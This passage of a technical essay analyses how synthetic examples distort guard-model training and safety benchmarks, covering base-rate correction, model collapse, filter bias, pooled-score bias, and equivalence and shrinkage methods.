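Filling a category also changes the proportion of harmful examples in the training data. Half of the *PersonaHate* training set is hateful, while self-harm made up 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled from users. A classifier trained on a balanced set gives probabilities that are correct, at best, for traffic in which half the prompts are harmful.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. For a text x, the odds of harm are

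$$\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{harm})}{P(x\mid \text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the text, and the second is the base rate expressed as odds. If the evidence means the same in training and in use, only the second factor changes. With a harmful share of π_t in training and a prevalence of π_u in use,

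$$\text{odds in use}=\text{odds from the classifier}\times\frac{\pi_u/(1-\pi_u)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

An output of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. A balanced training set has odds of 1, and a prevalence of 0.04% gives odds of 0.0004. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0004 = 0.0036, or a probability of about 0.36%. Of 1,000 prompts that this classifier scores at 90%, about four involve self-harm, rather than the 900 the score implies. A prompt is more likely than not to be harmful only if the classifier's output exceeds 99.96%.

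The correction multiplies all odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of prompts. If a team sends the 1,000 highest-scoring prompts to reviewers, the reviewers see the same prompts with or without it. The correction matters when someone reads a score as a probability, compares scores across categories with different training mixes, or keeps an old threshold after adding synthetic examples. In that last case, recall may rise only because the classifier now flags more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

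A change in class balance may account for part of the gains in Casula and Tonelli's experiment. About 26% of the posts in their source dataset were hateful, and repeating posts did not change that proportion. The word edits and many of the generated sets added equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, which raised the hateful share and so lowered the evidence the model needed to call a post hateful. Class balance is probably not the whole explanation, because F1 for the hateful class also rose, to .662 and .684, with two sets in which only about 300 hateful texts survived the filter.

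The corrected probability can be no more accurate than the prevalence estimate used to calculate it. If self-harm makes up 0.09% of traffic, as in the other sample from Markov and colleagues, an output of 90% is corrected to 0.80% instead of 0.36%. The formula is also valid only if the classifier's probabilities were correct for its training mix, which is not guaranteed.

A further assumption is that synthetic and real examples of a class look alike. The classifier learns the evidence from the training distribution q, but in use the evidence depends on the real distribution p. To be right for text x, the corrected odds need another factor,

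$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{harm})}{q(x\mid\text{harm})}\times\frac{q(x\mid\text{harmless})}{p(x\mid\text{harmless})}$$

The missing factor equals 1 for every text if each class has the same distribution in training and in use. In the earlier example of a narrow filter, 75% of the synthetic threats were explicit and 25% veiled, while real threats were evenly divided. If the harmless examples are representative, the factor is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, for explicit threats and 0.5/0.25, or 2, for veiled ones. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a model output of 90% should become about 0.24% for an explicit threat and 0.72% for a veiled one. The base-rate correction gives 0.36% for both, and changing the prevalence used in it could not make both estimates right.

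## What happens when models learn from earlier models' output

The experiments so far trained a model only once on generated text, so the errors are only as large as the gap between generated and real text. These errors can grow if a model trained on synthetic examples helps make the next set by writing examples, filtering them or supplying seeds. The result can be model collapse, a progressive loss of accuracy and of rare cases.

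In the constructed threats category, the narrow filter described earlier passes explicit threats three times as often as veiled ones, which leaves a set that is 25% veiled. A team that fills the category once stops there. Suppose the team instead fine-tunes its generator on the kept threats, has it write new ones in the proportions it has learned, and filters them the same way. Each round divides the odds of a veiled threat by three, so veiled threats make up 10% of the set after the second round, 3.6% after the third and 0.4% after the fifth.

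Training on synthetic data does not by itself start a loop in which errors compound. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that models that receive information only from stable sources do not collapse, even if all their training data is synthetic. A guard model trained on the output of an unchanging generator meets this condition. It inherits the generator's errors, but they do not compound.

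### How resampling loses a rare category

A loop can lose a category even without a filter. Imagine a model that learns the proportions of its training set exactly and writes D new texts at random in those proportions. The next model then trains on those texts alone. A category with share p is missing from the new set with probability

$$(1-p)^D$$

If self-harm makes up 0.04% of prompts and D = 5,000, the expected number of self-harm examples is two, and the chance of having none is 13.5%. Once a category has disappeared, no later model produces examples of it.

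The expected share nevertheless stays at 0.04% in every generation, because the draws favour no category. What grows is the spread across runs. After t generations the variance of the share is

$$p(1-p)\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{D}\right)^t\right]$$

which gives a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points after one generation and 0.09 after ten. By the fifth generation about 54% of runs have lost self-harm, and by the tenth about 71%. In the runs that still have it, its average share has risen to 0.14%, which is why the overall average does not move. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues for this reason that researchers should study what happens in almost every individual run and not only the average over runs.

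*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that in this simple model, a category with initial share q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. Self-harm, with an initial share of 0.04%, therefore has a 99.96% chance of disappearing.

A team that sets a quota for each category will not lose self-harm as a whole in this way, but it can still lose kinds of text within a category. In a set of 400 threats, a kind that makes up 0.5% also has an expected count of two, so it has the same 13.5% chance of disappearing in one round.

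### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output narrows to something that hardly resembles the original data. They identify finite samples as the main cause. A model that is too simple for the data, or a flawed training procedure, adds errors.

They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token block of the training set, fine-tuned another copy on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. With each generation, the output contained more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also a growing tail of text that the first model would never have produced. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance on real text declined only slightly.

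With no original text, the decline was larger but did not continue indefinitely. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers use the term "model collapse", Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the 2023 version of the experiment. Perplexity on real text rose, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so this method probably caused some of the narrowing.

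*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes three arrangements that Alemohammad and colleagues compared in their 2023 work on self-consuming models. One replaced the real data entirely, another added synthetic data to a fixed real dataset, and the third mixed in new real data each round. In one experiment with a face-image generator, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off.

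### Replacing data and accumulating it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if each round's synthetic data joins the earlier data instead of replacing it. They analysed a sequence of linear regressions with d input features, T examples per round and noise variance σ². If the data are replaced, the test error of the nth model is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

and if they accumulate, it is

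$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

After ten rounds, the squared error is ten times the first model's if each new batch replaces the earlier data, but only 1.55 times if the batches accumulate, and with accumulation it never exceeds 1.65 times. This is because the ith batch makes up 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The same calculation applies to the resampling example. If the original 5,000 texts stay in the training set, the standard deviation of self-harm's share never exceeds 0.04 points, however many rounds follow.

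Accumulation preserves only what the real data contained at the start. In the 13.5% of cases where the original 5,000 texts include no self-harm, keeping them does not help. The bound on later models' error is also a multiple of the first model's error, which is large when real data are scarce. With ten features, the first model's error is about 21 times larger with 20 real examples than with 200, and accumulation can keep later models' error near that high level.

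Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Test loss rose when each round's synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. Replacement still raised the loss, though more slowly, when the synthetic set was as large as the accumulated one, so size alone does not explain the benefit of accumulating data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, which makes them easier for a small model to reproduce than human writing would be.

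Their result for face images is closer to the problem of sparse categories. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The test error also rose slowly with each round. Keeping the original data therefore preserved common features better than rare ones.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the bound above because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays finite over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model trained on the mixture does as well as one trained on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic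 data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

Even a modest share of synthetic data can matter. If half of real threats are veiled but only a quarter of synthetic ones are, a dataset that is 10% synthetic will be 47.5% veiled, regardless of its size. This 2.5-point error is serious for a team with 100,000 real threats, whose sampling error is about 0.2 points, but negligible for a team with 20, whose sampling error is about 11 points. Results about small synthetic fractions are therefore most relevant to categories with many real examples.

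### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three are based on average error on real data: the error rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four describe changes in the shape of the distribution: variety shrinks to nothing, whole groups of cases disappear or merge, rare cases disappear, or invented cases appear. The eighth is a change in how fast error falls as the dataset grows.

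The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. Alemohammad and colleagues counted the doubled distance for face images as collapse because quality had worsened, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the distance levelled off. Even within one proof, the definitions can refer to separate effects. When models repeatedly fit a normal distribution to their predecessors' output, the variance shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts at random, not because the variance shrinks.

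How fast collapse happens also depends on how it is defined. In the resampling model, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly D times the entropy of the initial distribution, on average, until only one category remains. With D = 5,000 texts and 11 equally common categories, that is about 12,000 generations. A category with a 0.04% share, however, is more likely than not to disappear within five. For models pretrained on growing collections of real and synthetic web data, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect some rare cases to be lost. They consider it unclear how many or how quickly.

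### Filters inside the loop

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated retraining in which a verifier, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example. In the paper's regression model, the verifier accepts examples close enough to its own estimate of the truth. One round of filtering can reduce the retrained model's variance while adding bias if the verifier's estimate is wrong. Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not the end point.

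The gain can be large when the verifier is good. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its final digits were sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded severely and lost their variety. The improvement came from information already in the verifier. In a category with 20 real threats, the available verifier may be a guard model that recognises veiled threats poorly, and repeated filtering would then pull the generator towards what the guard model classifies as a threat.

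In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that compare synthetic examples with a small, unrepresentative set of real ones. They proved that, for normal distributions, always selecting the examples nearest a fixed target drives variety to zero. This happens even when synthetic data are added to the original data instead of replacing them, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the pool.

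Qiao and colleagues also ran ten rounds of retraining on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated four times as many images as needed and used a filter to select a quarter. With a skewed reference set, two of three standard filters gave images further from real ones than random selection did (Fréchet distances of 115 and 116, against 106, where lower is closer), and the third did slightly better at 102. All three covered less of the variety in the real images. Filters helped when the reference set was representative. On face images they also helped with a skewed reference set, perhaps because faces share so much structure. The researchers left the real training images out of the accumulating pool, so the experiment does not show how much keeping them would have helped.

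Combining references from several owners of real data worked better. A method that lets ten parties jointly score the synthetic images without sharing their real ones reduced the distance on CIFAR-10 to 71. Companies that each have a few real examples of threats could in principle do something similar if their categories matched.

Retained real data protects more against a biased filter when it makes up a larger share of the training set. In the threats example, suppose each training set combines newly filtered threats with a fixed, unfiltered group of real threats, half of which are veiled. If the real threats make up half of the set, veiled threats settle at about 32% of it. If only 20 of the 400 threats in the set are real, veiled threats settle at about 4%.

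### A rare class that keeps its count

Counting examples may not reveal the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained small image generators for six rounds on pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare class. Each round used 128 images, some fresh real ones and the rest from the previous generator. A classifier identified the bags, and those that scored at least as high as the median real bag formed a core of typical ones.

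Some runs also added random noise to the generator's internal codes before it produced images. With bags at 20% of the real data and 72 fresh images per round, the classifier still counted more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds. But the core had fallen to 57% of its proper share, compared with 82% without noise. The noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier accepted as bags, which hid the loss of typical bags. The table gives the share of runs in which the core ended below half its proper size.

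| Fresh real images per round | Noise | Runs that lost over half the core |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 128 | No | 42.2% |
| 72 of 128 | No | 8.9% |
| 72 of 128 | Yes | 35.4% |
| 112 of 128 | Yes | 7.8% |

Rarer classes did worse. When bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real data, 15 of 16 settings without noise had a risk above 20%. These results come from small image models, and random noise is at best loosely similar to careless paraphrasing. Still, a team that checks only whether each harm category has enough examples would miss the same kind of loss. The protection also requires real examples, which are scarce in sparse categories. Seventy-two fresh images contain about 14 real bags, but finding 14 self-harm prompts at a prevalence of 0.04% takes about 35,000 random prompts.

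### Where a safety pipeline becomes a loop

None of these experiments used a guard model or a harm category, and most concern whole distributions, often in the context of pretraining. The reassuring results depend on continuing to train on a large amount of real data. The mathematical argument that rare cases disappear applies to safety data more directly than the measured rates of decline do, because it requires only repeated sampling from a previous model's output.

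The most obvious loop comes from fine-tuning a generator on its own accepted examples. A guard model can also create a loop if it filters its successor's training data, because the successor then trains on few of the cases the first one missed. Seed prompts can create a less visible loop. The *HaloGuard 1.0* pipeline imitates existing prompts, and if those came from a language model, the imitations are already second-generation synthetic data, which a later team may use as seeds in turn.

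Active learning only partly feeds a model's output back into training, because most of the texts are real and people label them. But kinds of threats that the guard model scores low can stay out of the training data for many rounds unless the team also labels a random sample.

The loop breaks when a generator that has not trained on earlier sets writes every new set from the policy and the original real seeds. It also breaks when people, instead of the filter, judge the drafts. Keeping the 20 real threats in every training set prevents the kinds they represent from vanishing. Giving them extra weight limits the drift but reduces the effective sample size.

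New real data can restore a lost category, but random collection does so slowly. If 500 of the 5,000 texts in each round come from random traffic, the chance that they include any self-harm is about 18%. Active selection that makes self-harm ten times more common among those 500 texts raises the chance to about 87%, but only for the kinds of self-harm that the classifier can recognize.

These measures require a record of where each text came from. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) notes that earlier studies used either purely synthetic data or data in which the human-written samples were already identified. A developer can label its own synthetic examples when it makes them. Traffic and public datasets are harder to sort, because users send text that a chatbot has written or polished. If a pipeline treats all of this data as human-written, model output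 may get back into the data meant to correct it.

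## What synthetic examples do to a safety score

A developer who trains a guard model on poor synthetic examples can still discover the damage by testing the model on real ones. This test is less reliable when the test set is partly synthetic too. If a category has few real examples, a team may add synthetic ones until it has a round number, such as 100, and then report one score for the mixture.

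### The bias of a pooled score

Let r be a guard model's true recall, g its synthetic–real gap and s the synthetic share of the test set. If the real examples are a fair sample of the target distribution, they contribute r on average, while the synthetic ones contribute r + g. The expected pooled score is

$$(1-s)\,r+s\,(r+g)=r+s\,g$$

so the bias is the synthetic share times the gap.

Suppose the true recall is 75% in the constructed threats category, which has 20 real prompts. The team adds 80 synthetic threats, of which the guard model catches 85% on average. This is a gap of 10 percentage points, the size the narrow filter described earlier produced. The synthetic share is 0.8, so the expected score is 75% + 0.8 × 10 points = 83%.

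Treating the 100 prompts as one sample gives a misleading confidence interval. At a score of 83%, the usual 95% interval (score ± 1.96 standard errors) is about 76% to 90%, which excludes the true recall. The Wilson interval, 74.5% to 89.1%, barely includes it. Over many test sets built this way, either interval would miss the true recall about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

With 800 synthetic threats instead of 80, the expected score rises to 84.8% and the Wilson interval narrows to about 82–87%. The real prompts make up 2.4% of this larger test set, so they have almost no influence on the score.

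The pooled score can still be a more accurate single estimate than the score from the real prompts alone. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 9.7 points with only the 20 real prompts, 8.8 points with 80 synthetic prompts added and 9.8 points with 800. The error is lowest, at about 8 points, with roughly 18 synthetic prompts, but a team would have to know the gap between real and synthetic scores to calculate that number.

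The bias also affects comparisons over time. Suppose a guard model scores 10 points higher on a category's synthetic examples than on its real ones. If a new edition of the benchmark raises the category's synthetic share from 30% to 70%, the model's score in that category goes up by four points even though the model has not changed.

### A benchmark that reports its sources

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, evaluated 33 safety filters, including guard models and general chatbots prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. Their main set of user prompts has 300 harmless prompts and 1,100 harmful ones, 100 in each of 11 categories. For most categories, they wrote 30 prompts themselves, took 40 from existing safety datasets and generated 30. They declined on ethical grounds to write prompts about harm to minors, and existing datasets had too few, so 70 of the 100 in that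 category are synthetic. A category covering plagiarism, spam and similar abuses has 40 synthetic prompts, which brings the total to 380.

An uncensored model derived from a Mistral AI model wrote the synthetic prompts in batches, using a list of earlier prompts to avoid repeats. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 usually selected 40 of about 60 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 30 by hand.

In the first run, a small Mistral model, Ministral 3B, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and ranked first by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was recognizing text written by a related model. They trained a model from outside the test pool to rewrite Mistral-style text in more human phrasing, then used it to paraphrase the synthetic prompts. Ministral's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

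Three per cent of 1,100 prompts is 33. Only the 380 synthetic prompts had changed, so recall on those must have fallen by about 9 points, or between 6 and 12 given the rounding.

That estimate does not fit the later, more careful results, in which Ministral caught 91.2% of the 720 human-written prompts. Even perfect recall on the synthetic prompts would have given it only 94.2% overall. The first run used an earlier evaluation set-up, which must have produced higher scores on human-written prompts as well. In the later results Ministral also caught 96.1% of the paraphrased prompts, so the fall could be at most 3.9 points. The first run gives reason to suspect that models related to the generator have an advantage, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of that advantage.

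Paraphrasing can change not only a prompt's style but also how easy it is to recognize as harmful. For example, a prompt about using a shell corporation to hide income became a more obviously harmful request for an offshore company "for money laundering purposes".

### What remained after paraphrasing

After paraphrasing, 20 of the 24 systems tested on this set still caught a larger share of the synthetic prompts than of the human-written ones. The median difference across all 24 was 2.8 points. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that six of these systems caught.

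| System | Researchers' own prompts | Existing datasets | All human-written | Synthetic | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.9% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 77.4% | +19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% | 79.0% | 69.7% | 81.9% | +12.2 |
| Ministral 3B | 89.7% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 96.1% | +4.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 97.9% | 95.0% | 94.7% | −0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 98.0% | 94.2% | 92.3% | −1.9 |
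| gpt-oss-20b | 66.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% | 51.8% | −15.0 |

The median gap combines two opposite results. The synthetic prompts were easier than the researchers' own prompts for 23 of the 24 systems, by a median of about 9 points. They were harder than prompts from existing datasets for 17 systems, and the median gap was about −2 points. Neither comparison measures the gap between synthetic and real prompts, because the benchmark contains no sample of deployment traffic and people wrote many of its prompts specifically for safety tests.

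Part of the gap comes from the mix of categories. Harm to minors accounts for 70 of the 380 synthetic prompts but only 30 of the 720 human-written ones, and it was the easiest category on average. Even if synthetic and human-written prompts within each category were equally hard, the difference in mix would make the synthetic set about 0.8 points easier, based on the average detection rate in each category.

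The pooled-score formula reproduces the published figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 57.8% of the human-written prompts. Adding 380/1,100 × 19.6, or 6.8 points, gives its reported score of 64.6%.

### Fingerprints and self-preference

A fingerprint is a statistical pattern in a model's writing that reveals where the text came from. In a test set, it can produce self-preference, in which a system does better on text generated by itself or a closely related model.

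Four of the 24 systems are built on Mistral models. Their median gap after paraphrasing was 3.5 points, against 2.8 for the other 20. Each gap is uncertain by 3 to 6 points, so a small remaining advantage is possible. Waibl and colleagues also ran five prompts of each kind through commercial detectors of AI-written text. The detectors flagged the original synthetic prompts at 95% to 100% but rated the paraphrased ones much like human writing. The samples were small and the detectors test for machine style in general, so a weaker Mistral fingerprint could remain.

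The two Claude models have the largest gaps, and one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, selected the synthetic prompts. It was told to reject vague, trivial or implausible candidates, and it may have kept the ones whose harm it could easily see. But selection may not explain all of Haiku's 19.6-point gap. About 4 points come from the category mix, because Haiku caught 95% of prompts about harm to minors. Haiku also did unusually badly on the researchers' own prompts, and it scored only 8.2 points higher on synthetic prompts than on existing datasets. OpenAI's moderation model, which had no part in the selection, has a gap of 9.9 points.

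The benchmark's second content-moderation set tests whether systems recognize harmful responses. All the responses are synthetic, and the Mistral-derived model wrote them before they were paraphrased. Ministral has the highest recall on this set, 96.1%, but its lead over the next four systems is not statistically significant, and it flags 6.9% of harmless pairs. The set has no human-written responses for comparison, so it can't show whether Ministral's connection to the model that wrote the responses raised its recall.

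A small side experiment suggests that a fingerprint can be invisible to readers. Waibl and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a harmless story about a boy on a bicycle, once on its own and once just after a summary about atomic weapons. A fresh copy of Sonnet, given only the two stories, picked the second as more threatening. It chose correctly in all ten scenarios of this kind, but did no better than chance when the earlier topic was bananas. The effect was weaker in Sonnet 4.6 and unreliable across model families. The researchers asked Sonnet seven separate times to explain one such choice, and it gave conflicting reasons, so asking a model whether it noticed a fingerprint is probably not a useful check.

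### Absolute scores and rankings

A gap that is the same for every system raises all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. For systems A and B tested on the same mixture,

$$\text{pooled difference}=(r_A-r_B)+s\,(g_A-g_B)$$

so the ranking is at risk only if the gaps differ between systems.

Evidence from search engines supports this distinction. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied a collection with 51 queries from people, 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by an older model, T5. Human experts and GPT-4 both judged which documents were relevant. Systems tended to score higher on synthetic queries. With human judges, a query from GPT-4 raised NDCG by 0.059. NDCG measures how well a system puts relevant documents first, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's judgments were also more generous than the experts'. The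 ranking of the systems still agreed moderately to strongly with the ranking from the all-human test.

GPT-4's judgments also showed some favouritism towards systems built on GPT models, but it was inconsistent. These systems gained 0.032 in mean average precision, but their 0.018 gain in NDCG was not statistically significant, and systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.027 in mean average precision. The results from Rahmani and colleagues offer limited support for trusting synthetic rankings because they come from only 31 synthetic queries in one collection, and they do not cover harm categories.

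In the safety benchmark, the gaps differ enough between systems to reverse some rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 beats gpt-oss-20b on the full set (64.6% to 61.9%) but loses to it on the human-written prompts (57.8% to 66.8%). This comparison is imperfect because gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the prompts, which do not count towards its score. Ministral 3B ranks first on the synthetic prompts and ninth on the human-written ones, although only one point separates fourth place from ninth on the human-written prompts.

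Whether a detector scores higher on synthetic or human text can also depend on the generator. Shen and colleagues tested eight hate-speech detectors on text from six models and on human posts from social media. Macro-F1 was higher on the generated text in 46 of the 48 pairings of detector and model. One of the two exceptions was Google's detector, Perspective, on text from GPT-4, where it scored 0.621, compared with 0.679 on human posts. Perspective scored 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5, so switching the generator from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have lowered the score by 0.26 with the same detector.

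The reversal came at least partly from false positives. In Shen and colleagues' data, 17% of the harmless texts from GPT-3.5 contained profanity, compared with 53% of those from GPT-4, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. Synthetic harmless examples therefore need to be compared with real ones separately, since a gap in the false-positive rate can offset or hide a gap in recall. The F1 scores do not measure either gap cleanly, because 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 31% of the GPT-4 texts.

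### Averages over categories

Benchmarks often give every category equal weight in an overall score. Suppose two of 11 categories are 80% synthetic, the rest are entirely real, and scores on synthetic examples in those two categories are 10 points higher than on real ones. The two sparse categories are each off by 8 points, but the average is off by only 2 × 8/11, or about 1.5 points. A reader who checks whether the average looks plausible will not notice the error. If the gaps are in opposite directions, the errors can cancel. Weighting categories by their prevalence would hide the errors even more, because sparse categories would then hardly affect the average.

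Giving every category the same number of prompts also makes the scores look equally precise. A system that catches 90 of the 100 prompts about harm to minors gets a Wilson interval of 83% to 94%, the same as it would for catching 90 of 100 in any other category. But people wrote only 30 of those prompts, and catching 27 of 30 would give an interval of 74% to 97%.

### Looking for a gap

The simplest remedy is to publish separate real and synthetic scores for each category, along with the number of examples behind each score. If the guard model in the threats example catches 15 of 20 real prompts and 68 of 80 synthetic ones, the 95% intervals are 53% to 89% for the real prompts and 76% to 91% for the synthetic ones. The estimated gap is 10 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −11 to +31, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one three times as large as the estimate.

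A team can calculate how many examples it needs to detect a gap. For two independent groups of n examples with recalls p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With recalls of 75% and 85%, this gives about 250 examples per group. Finding 250 real threats is much harder than generating 250 synthetic ones. Even with unlimited synthetic threats, the team would need about 150 real ones. At a prevalence of 0.017%, finding that many would mean reading nearly 900,000 random prompts. With only 20 real threats, the team has about an 18% chance of detecting the 10-point gap, however many synthetic threats it generates.

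Pairing helps if each synthetic example is a rewrite of a real one, because only the pairs where the guard model's verdict changes affect the comparison. If the guard model catches only the rewrite in 12% of pairs and only the original in 2%, about 110 pairs would be enough to detect the same 10-point gap.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell real examples from synthetic ones and test it on held-out examples. If it does reliably better than chance, the two distributions differ. The guard model's score may still be accurate, because the difference may lie in punctuation or some other feature that the guard model ignores.

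Failing to tell them apart is weak evidence too. The guard model can itself serve as such a classifier if "flagged" counts as a guess that the text is synthetic. With equal numbers of real and synthetic threats, its accuracy would be

$$\tfrac12(r+g)+\tfrac12(1-r)=\tfrac12+\tfrac g2$$

or 55% for a gap of 10 points. A classifier that guesses right only 55% of the time looks almost useless, yet this small difference is enough to turn a recall of 75% into a score of 85%. With 20 real examples, a team could not distinguish 55% from chance.

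### Showing that a gap is small

A test may find no significant difference because it had too few examples. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the difference is small. The team decides in advance on the largest difference it would tolerate, δ, and accepts the synthetic examples only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference of +δ or more and one against a difference of −δ or less.

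If the team can accept a bias of B points, the pooled-score formula gives δ = B/s. For B = 2 points, the gap can be as large as about 6.7 points in a category that is 30% synthetic, but only 2.5 points in one that is 80% synthetic. The sparsest categories need the strictest test because they have the largest share of synthetic examples.

Sparse categories are also the least likely to have enough real examples to pass an equivalence test. If the true recall is 75% on both real and synthetic examples, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points requires about 1,300 examples per group, and within 2.5 points more than 5,000. With 20 real prompts, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 16 points on each side even with unlimited synthetic examples, so the test can't rule out a gap smaller than that.

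In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots harmful text written by an uncensored model, along with an innocent instruction, such as to translate it. To check whether synthetic text affects the results, they had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan and kept the 184 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation model still flagged. They then ran nine chatbots on both versions of each post and counted how many of nine tasks led to a harmful response.

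The averages were very close. The largest difference was for the chatbot Vicuna, with 4.10 tasks for the real posts and 4.01 for the rewrites. Chu and colleagues report "no significant differences" and conclude that using synthetic data was proper. They do not name a test, give an interval or set a margin, so the published figures do not establish equivalence, although it may well hold. For example, if the differences between paired posts had a standard deviation of 1.5 tasks, the 90% interval for Vicuna's average difference would run from −0.28 to +0.09 tasks, which would establish equivalence within 0.3 tasks but not within 0.2.

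Even a proper equivalence test on these pairs would apply only to rewritten text. The main experiments used text from questions and answers that a model invented, which could lack kinds of harm that a rewritten post keeps from the original. Dropping the 16 rewrites that the moderation model no longer flagged also removed some of the pairs that changed most.

A successful test would apply only to the systems it included. In the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, gaps on the same 380 synthetic prompts ranged from −15.0 to +19.6 points, so a developer who shows that the prompts are a fair substitute when testing one guard model has to repeat the check for the next model.

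## Estimating a sparse category from the other categories

A team with 20 real threats has too few to check whether synthetic ones are a fair substitute. But it may have hundreds of real prompts in other categories, and the guard model's recall on those is some evidence about its recall on threats. The team can combine the recall measured on its 20 threats with the average recall on the other categories, a method statisticians call partial pooling, shrinkage or borrowing strength.

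### Stein's result and the baseball example

Suppose someone measures several quantities with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* that with three or more quantities, another method has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Noise tends to spread measurements out, so pulling them towards a fixed point brings them closer to the truth as a group.

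James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula. For k measurements Xᵢ with variance 1 and an initial guess m, the estimates are

$$\hat\theta_i=m+\left(1-\frac{k-2}{S}\right)(X_i-m),\qquad S=\sum_j (X_j-m)^2$$

The expected total squared error of the raw measurements is k. The formula's expected error is always lower, and falls to 2 when every true value equals the guess. If the true values are far from the guess, S is large and the formula changes the measurements little. The method therefore reduces total error even when the quantities are unrelated, but the reduction is large only if their true values are close to the guess.

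In the best-known application, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. It transformed the averages to make their variances nearly equal and used the players' overall mean as the guess. The formula gave a player's own record a weight of only 0.21. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players.

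Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He had hit .400 and went on to hit .346, the best of the group, but the formula had predicted .290. Efron and Morris included him because they knew he was an exceptional hitter and expected the method to do badly on such a player.

### The Fay–Herriot model

Harm categories have different numbers of prompts, so some need more shrinkage than others. Fay and Herriot dealt with the same problem in 1979, when they estimated average incomes in small American towns. In its simplest form, their model has two parts:

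$$y_i=\theta_i+e_i,\quad e_i\sim N(0,\sigma_i^2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_i=\mu+v_i,\quad v_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

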